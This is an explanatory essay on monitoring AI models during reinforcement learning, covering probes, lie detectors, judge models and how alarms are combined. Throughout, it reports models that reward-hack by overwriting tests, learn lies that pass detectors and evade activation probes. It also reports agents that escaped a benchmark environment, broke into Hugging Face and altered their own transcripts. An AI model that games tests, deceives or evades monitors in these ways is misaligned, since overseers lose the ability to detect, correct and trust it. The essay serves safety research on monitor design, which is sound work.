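In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule rewards a model's attempts at tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more common. Suppose developers subtract a penalty whenever a monitor flags cheating, and the monitor catches 90 out of 100 cheating episodes. Training then cuts the kind it catches to 9 episodes and leaves the 10 it misses unchanged. The monitor now catches 9 out of 19, so its catch rate has fallen from 90% to 47%, although neither kind has become harder to detect. The missed kind still earns its full reward, so it may also spread. The last row of the table shows the hypothetical case in which it grows to 60 episodes.

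| | Caught | Missed | Total | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| The caught kind becomes rare | 9 | 10 | 19 | 47% |
| The missed kind then spreads | 9 | 60 | 69 | 13% |

In the second row, the penalty helps a lot, cutting cheating by 81%. But the developers see only the alarms. If they assume the catch rate is still 90%, they will infer from nine alarms that there were about 10 cheating episodes, when there were actually 19 or 69.

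*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports this kind of selection in practice. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on coding tasks that it could pass by overwriting the tests, and penalised it whenever a probe or a judge model flagged its answer. Most runs still ended in cheating. In the runs with a probe, the model first learned kinds of cheating that the probe already missed. The changes in its activations that lowered the probe's score came only after cheating had become common. Other researchers have also trained models to evade activation monitors.

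The pattern of a monitor's errors can matter more than their number. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

The rewards help explain this. A successful hack earned 3.5 points, minus 3 if the monitor flagged it. If a monitor is right 90% of the time and its errors are random, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average, less than the roughly 1.25 points for an honest attempt. But a real monitor's errors tend to cluster. If it nearly always misses one kind of hack, that kind earns close to 3.5 points, however accurate the monitor is overall.

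Developers can also discard flagged episodes instead of penalising them. With probes, this prevented the shift in activations, but the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe missed. Discarding worked better in a medical task when combined with a more sensitive threshold and easier questions. The model could earn points by agreeing with patients' mistaken guesses, and a simple probe penalty didn't reduce this, but the combination brought it down to the level of a model trained without the loophole.

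### When lie detectors produced honest models

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when training with a monitor makes a model honest. They built about 65,000 examples, each with some information the assistant has, a user's question about it, and two possible answers, one true and one that contradicts the information. In their simulation, low-cost labellers prefer lies they don't notice, while experts prefer the truth. A probe trained on 5% of the examples sends suspicious answers to the experts. An undetected lie is worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1, so a model that could fool the detector every time would do best by lying.

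They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the resulting preferences, using either answers it generated itself or the fixed pairs.

| Training method | Detector's catch rate | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Model tries out its own answers | 95% | 8% |
| Model tries out its own answers | 57% | 93% |
| Model learns from fixed pairs | 82% | 15% |

When the model learned by trying out its own answers, its rate of lying jumped above 85% at catch rates below about 70%. When it learned from fixed pairs of answers instead, it lied less than 25% of the time at realistic catch rates, probably because it never found out which of its own lies would go undetected.

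The average reward for lying can't explain the 93%. With a 57% catch rate, a lie chosen at random earns 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 × 1 = 0.29 points on average, less than the 1 point for the truth. The model had learned to tell the kinds of lies that pass, and nearly all its answers scored below the detector's threshold. Cundy and Gleave computed these scores from the original model's activations, so the low scores came from what the trained model said, not from a change in its internal representations. Many of the lies still scored well above true answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

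The third condition was a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which was already fairly honest. When the monitor caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty pushed lying towards zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies. When the monitor caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. When the detector caught 99% of lies during labelling, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. The trend is promising, but 14% is still a lot.

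A high catch rate can also bring many false positives. When the researchers trained the detector on a different set of lies and used it on Qwen models, it flagged more than 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies. The conditions that favour honesty may therefore be hard to meet without labelled lies from the same kind of task. In both studies the detector only helped to label the data. Using it to score the model directly during reinforcement learning, which neither study did, may be riskier.

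### What training does to the probe

Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire tested direct scoring in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). They gave a Qwen model number puzzles and told it not to open a file containing the target number. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts in which it opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

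The effect on the original probe depended on how training used its score. When the score only changed the reward, the probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90. When training also adjusted the model's weights directly to lower the score, the probe's accuracy fell to 0.57, barely better than chance. In every case, a new probe fitted to the trained model reached 0.97 or 0.98.

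Fel and colleagues measured these accuracies on episodes from the model before training. The new probes' accuracy therefore shows that the information was still in the activations, but not that the probes would catch a new kind of cheating that training had favoured.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found that fixed probes were a poor training signal, because the model learned to satisfy them while still giving harmful answers. Updating the probes throughout training worked much better, raising honesty on MASK from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. Newly trained probes could still separate honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly.

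The same method made models less harmful, but they rarely refused outright. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb" (very tasty) dish. That answer is safe, but if a model really interpreted harmful requests as innocent, a recognition monitor would have nothing to detect.

A monitor for categories of harm is easier to rebuild after training than a recognition monitor. Its labels come from a written definition, so developers can refit the probe to the new model using the same examples. A recognition monitor's labels depend on what the model treats as wrong, which might also change if training rewards cheating.

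A category monitor can also run the text through a frozen copy of the original model and use that copy's activations, which training can't change. This would defeat the purpose of a recognition monitor, because it would measure the original model's assessment of the text instead of the new model's.

Training also probably puts more pressure on models to evade recognition monitors than category monitors. Tasks seldom reward a model for helping with weapons, but they often accidentally reward cheating, which is the kind of conduct recognition monitors are meant to catch. The same pressure would apply to a category monitor for cheating, and the model might learn a way to cheat that isn't on the monitor's list.

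### A model that knows it is watched

Models can respond to cues that a monitor is present. In one sales task in *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), an untrained base model raised the possibility that it was being tested in 25% of episodes with such a cue and in 10% without one. In another task, the cue made almost no difference. The trained versions all showed more evaluation awareness with the cue than without it.

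A monitor works as intended if a model behaves well because it knows the monitor is always running. The worry is that a model will use what it knows about the monitor to misbehave without setting off an alarm. Knowing which harms the monitor looks for would help it do this. For example, an agent that knows its monitor looks for cyberattacks and weapons could instead do damage through ordinary-looking changes to files.

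Knowing about a recognition monitor would probably help a model evade it less than knowing about a category monitor would, because the model would have to change how it represents its own conduct, and it isn't clear that models can do this deliberately. A model could still convince itself that its conduct was justified, as Claude Mythos 5 may have done when it attacked real people.

There is little direct evidence on this question. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) tested probes on groups of AI agents that secretly colluded. The agents still colluded when told they were being evaluated. The average AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.07 for four of the five detection methods and rose from 0.55 to 0.66 for the fifth. The drops are modest, but knowing about an evaluation is different from having a reason to avoid a particular probe. Cooney and colleagues didn't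 put their lie detectors under adversarial pressure either, and they suggest that strong claims of reliability may require contests in which one team trains models against the detectors.

### Should developers train against monitors?

Many safety researchers think developers should keep interpretability tools out of training to preserve an independent check. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an April 2026 post about the dispute, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning from 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out.) The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique", because it can teach a model to defeat the tools that reveal its misbehavior.

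The same post describes an example by Matt MacDermott that shows how useful an independent check can be. Suppose 10 of every 100 models a developer might train are aligned, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer uses the test only to reject finished models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer trains against the test, and the test is easy to get around, nearly every model passes and the chance stays at about 10%.

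Neel Nanda argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and that a model's internals might specify some goals better than text can. For example, they might show whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. In the discussion of the post, Bronson Schoen objected that developers can still check the internals after training on behaviour, but may have nothing deeper to check after training on internals. Nanda replied that there are many ways to read internals, and that the others may still work if one breaks.

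Nanda was more worried about probes that developers keep retraining. He expected retraining to make the method more effective but to produce models that are hard to probe. The results on honesty and harmfulness support the first prediction but have not yet supported the second.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours training against strong and varied monitors while keeping others for evaluation. Its main evidence includes an Anthropic experiment that rewarded a model for putting hidden flaws into code. The model learned to use its reasoning to get past either a monitor of its output or a monitor of its reasoning, but not both together. This supports combining monitors with different weaknesses, although it doesn't show that a more capable model would also fail to get past both.

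Keeping a monitor out of training doesn't guarantee that it will keep working. When Wong and colleagues trained a model against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%.

The Aether Research post *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found similar effects in probes and language-model monitors. When one run trained the model against a weak monitor, the AUROC of a stronger monitor not used in training fell from 0.996 to 0.810, because honest answers had come to look suspicious too. Training against a strong monitor was much safer. It rarely taught the model to evade that monitor and tended to make the other monitors better at separating cheating from honest work. These results come from one small model in one coding environment, and many of the error bars are wide.

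The evidence favours training against strong monitors rather than weak ones, and testing whether the monitors kept for evaluation still work. Testing them during training would catch a decline earlier, but developers who keep adjusting the training until those monitors stop raising alarms are in effect training against them too. If only one kind of monitor can stay out of training, there is a good case for choosing the recognition monitor, because developers can't rebuild it from a written definition.

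## Which monitor suits which danger, and can they be combined?

Category monitors suit misuse, and recognition monitors suit misalignment. Running both produces more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if adding the second monitor catches more harm than lowering the first monitor's threshold would.

### Misuse and the developer's policy

If a company forbids help with nerve agents, the rule applies even when the model believes a user's story about vaccine research. The monitor should therefore compare the exchange with the policy, as the probe systems at Anthropic and Google do. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* points out that both systems target misuse and don't address misalignment problems, such as a model learning to evade the probe during reinforcement learning.

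The model's own judgment can still help enforce a policy. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses on Claude. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how high a priority the conversation is for human review. The method takes little extra compute because the system has already stored Claude's computations for the conversation, so Claude only has to read the instruction and write a few tokens.

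At a 1% false-alarm rate, Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures leave out any misuse that the stronger classifier missed. Self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. A user who persuades the model could presumably bias its assessment too, which is a good reason to use self-assessment as an additional layer, as Anthropic does.

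### Misalignment and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Goodfire, the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on the benchmark.

A category monitor for cyberattacks would probably have been little use here, because the benchmark consisted of hacking and the monitor would have raised alarms throughout the permitted work too. The agents' misconduct was attacking a system without permission. If their activations represented that lack of permission, a recognition monitor could have distinguished the break-in from the permitted hacking.

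Nobody seems to have checked the agents' activations. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that neither OpenAI's report nor the one by METR, an independent evaluator, mentions activations or interpretability. The outside investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry sees this as a reason to monitor activations, which don't depend on what the agents choose to write.

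The incident is weaker evidence for activation monitors than it looks. OpenAI says its existing monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running.

Written reasoning may become less informative, though. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If an agent plans misconduct without writing it down, its activations may be the only evidence of the plan before it acts.

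Goodfire's probes for reward hacking catch some cheating that monitors reading the model's written reasoning miss. Goodfire checked what the probes' signal meant by finding the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One was about computers designed to do well on speed tests without being fast in ordinary use, and another was about a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. The signal therefore isn't limited to code that looks like cheating. But both texts describe cheating by something other than the model reading them, so the signal may respond to cheating as a topic as well as to the model's recognition of its own cheating.

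According to AISI's primer, monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. A recognition monitor can't detect honest mistakes, and ordinary security software can often catch an unauthorised action by checking it against a list of permissions. Unsanctioned strategies are the best reason to use a recognition monitor, because an agent can carry one out through steps that each look permissible.

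### What developers do now

Activation monitors are still a supplement to other methods. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical monitoring setup as one frontier agent reviewing another's actions and written reasoning.

OpenAI's internal system follows its activation probes with a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. The company expects continuous monitoring to add roughly 20% to the computation used by the work it monitors, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Since probes use very little computation, most of the increase presumably comes from the models that review and investigate.

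The aims also depend on who is using the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) plans close monitoring of behaviour for models used internally, and protection against both misuse and misalignment for models released to the public. This makes sense because a company's own staff are less likely than the public to ask for help with a weapon, while an internal agent may have access to the systems that train its successors.

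*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering of models to work on specific safety problems and measure progress on them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but simpler tools such as linear probes were better at detecting a concept the researchers already had in mind. Developers can therefore use probes to raise alarms about known targets and more exploratory tools to investigate those alarms.

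Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and that one focus is monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, such as the natural language autoencoders that revealed unstated suspicion in Opus 4.6. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which seems right given how often the translations contain false details.

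### Two monitors and one false-alarm budget

Suppose monitor A catches 80% of harmful cases and monitor B catches 60%, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, and the system raises an alarm if either one fires. If their misses are independent, B catches 60% of the cases that A misses, so 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of harmful cases get past both. If B catches only cases that A also catches, 20% get past both, the same as with A alone.

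False alarms can add up in the same way. The combined rate stays at 1% if the two monitors flag the same harmless cases, and reaches 2% if they flag entirely different ones. A fair test therefore compares the combination with A alone at a threshold that allows a 2% false-alarm rate.

A larger false-alarm budget helps some monitors more than others. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that combine activations with the visible text. Doubling the budget from 5% to 10% raised the catch rate from 64% to 74% on high-stakes requests, and from 72% to 78% when the monitor had to predict refusals. In the table, A's gain of 6 percentage points is an assumption.

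| System | False-alarm rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1% | 80% |
| A alone, lower threshold | 2% | 86% |
| A or B, independent misses | 1–2% | 92% |
| A or B, B catches nothing new | 1–2% | 80% |

Of every 100 harmful cases, A misses 20, and lowering its threshold catches 6 of them. If the two monitors' false alarms don't overlap, B is worth adding only if it catches more than 6 of the 20. B's overall catch rate of 60% doesn't show how many of these it would catch, but developers can find out by running B on the cases A missed.

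McKenzie and colleagues also expect that combining a probe with a language model will improve accuracy, as long as the two make sufficiently uncorrelated errors. Henry quotes Nanda, who argues that even a signal that misses many things adds value if it meets the same condition.

Together, monitors with different targets may catch more cases than they would if their misses were independent overall. The invented example below has 60 cases of misuse and 40 of misalignment, and the two monitors' misses are independent within each group.

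| Monitor | Misuse caught (of 60) | Misalignment caught (of 40) | Total caught (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 54 | 2 | 56 |
| Recognition | 24 | 28 | 52 |
| Either | 56.4 | 28.6 | 85 |

Together, the monitors catch more than the roughly 79 cases we would expect from their separate totals of 56 and 52 if their detections were independent. This is because most of the category monitor's misses are cases of misalignment, where the recognition monitor does best. Lowering the category monitor's threshold would be a poor substitute for adding the recognition monitor, because the category monitor barely responds to misalignment.

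For misuse alone, the case for a second monitor is weaker. In this example, the recognition monitor adds only 2.4 catches to the category monitor's 54. In practice it might add fewer, because the two monitors may well tend to miss the same cases.

Developers can also require both monitors to fire. If A and B make errors independently, that rule catches only 48% of harmful cases, but its false-alarm rate is 0.01%. Among a million harmless exchanges, about 19,900 would set off at least one monitor and about 100 would set off both. A service could review exchanges that set off only one monitor and immediately block those that set off both.

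### Alarms over a long task

An agent may take hundreds of steps, and a monitor that checks each step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Gao gives the formula for n checks that each have a false-alarm rate of p and make independent errors:

share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, ten checks disrupt 40% of harmless tasks. At a 1% rate, one monitor that checks every step disrupts 18% of harmless 20-step tasks, and two monitors disrupt 33%. The true shares will be lower if false alarms cluster in the same tasks. To guarantee that two monitors disrupt no more than 1% of harmless 20-step tasks, regardless of how the false alarms are distributed, a developer has to divide that 1% among 40 checks, which allows each check a false-alarm rate of 0.025%.

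Setting such strict thresholds takes many harmless examples. Gao shows that a developer needs a sample of at least 59 independent harmless tasks to be 95% confident that a monitor will disrupt no more than 5% of harmless tasks, even if the threshold is set at the highest score in the sample. With fewer, there is more than a 5% chance that the sample contains none of the highest-scoring 5% of tasks, which would make the threshold too low. A 1% limit requires 299 tasks. Splitting that limit equally between two monitors raises the requirement to 598, although both can use the same tasks.

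A large sample doesn't help if real tasks differ from those in it. Gao also tested monitors on agents that had just read a tool's output containing planted instructions. The monitors had to predict whether an agent would follow the instructions, and each case consisted of ten attempts. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Two others, with thresholds meant for a 10% false-alarm rate, had actual rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. The sample is small, but a developer who relied on the intended rates when combining these monitors would badly underestimate the disruption.

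### When the monitors disagree

Each of the four running cases produces a different pattern of alarms. Real monitors make errors, so a reviewer has to consider more than one explanation for each pattern.

| Alarms | Running case | Another explanation | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Disguised weapons request | A crime novel and an over-cautious model | Whether the reply gave real help |
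| Category only | Malware analysis | An attacker who has fooled the model | Proof of the user's role from outside the conversation |
| Recognition only | Altered tests | A model that is reading about cheating, or that suspects a test | What the agent had permission to change |
| Neither | Persuaded model | Ordinary harmless work | No alarm prompts a check |

An alarm from the category monitor can be real even when the recognition monitor doesn't fire. Suppose 10% of category alarms are real, and the recognition monitor catches 60% of real attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate. The chance that the attack is real rises to 87% if the recognition monitor also fires, and falls to about 4% if it doesn't.

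That 4% doesn't justify giving the case a low priority, because attackers differ. One who has persuaded the model is much less likely than the average attacker to set off the recognition monitor. Dismissing every category-only alarm would avoid flagging the security team that analyses malware, but it would also miss the attackers who are best at lying about their authority.

When only the recognition monitor raises an alarm, the list of harms may have a gap. If reviewers confirm that the coding agent altered its tests without permission, the developer can collect similar cases and train a category monitor for test tampering. That monitor could catch tampering by a later model that no longer recognizes it as wrong. If the reviewers find nothing wrong, the developer can use the case as a harmless example to improve the recognition monitor.

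The persuaded agent deletes the charity's records without setting off either monitor. Anthropic's finding that motivated reasoning contributed to real incidents suggests that such cases are plausible. The charity could require a trustee's approval for large deletions and keep backups that the agent can't reach. Reviewing a random sample of sessions without alarms would also give the developer some idea of how much both monitors miss.

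### What each alarm can justify

A category alarm can justify blocking a reply, because the company can point to a written rule and the user can appeal. If the user proves the work is legitimate, the company can restore access, and the main harm from the error is a delay.

A recognition alarm is harder to explain. It means that an agent's activations resemble those from earlier examples of misconduct, which is a reason to look at what the agent did. Nanda points out that a model that introduces a security flaw into important monitoring code might just be confused. Nanda thinks people won't respond properly to such an incident without a rigorous account of what happened, why, and whether it matters. Retraining or withdrawing a model because of a probe score alone would therefore be premature.

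An agent can do harm before an investigation finishes, so a developer may need to pause it first. eWeek reports that OpenAI halts the process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm. This rule is easier to defend for a company's own research agents than for a customer's overnight job, because a mistaken halt disrupts the company's own work. For customers, a developer could pause only actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending money.

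Training may produce far too many alarms to investigate one by one. Goodfire tested three leading open models on three agentic benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. It suggests pausing runs to stop hacks in progress, and using the alarms to find broken or impossible tasks that encourage cheating. If 400 of 500 alarms come from the same task, the task probably has a loophole, and the developer can fix it without deciding whether each attempt was deliberate. Fixing the task also keeps the probe's score out of the training reward.
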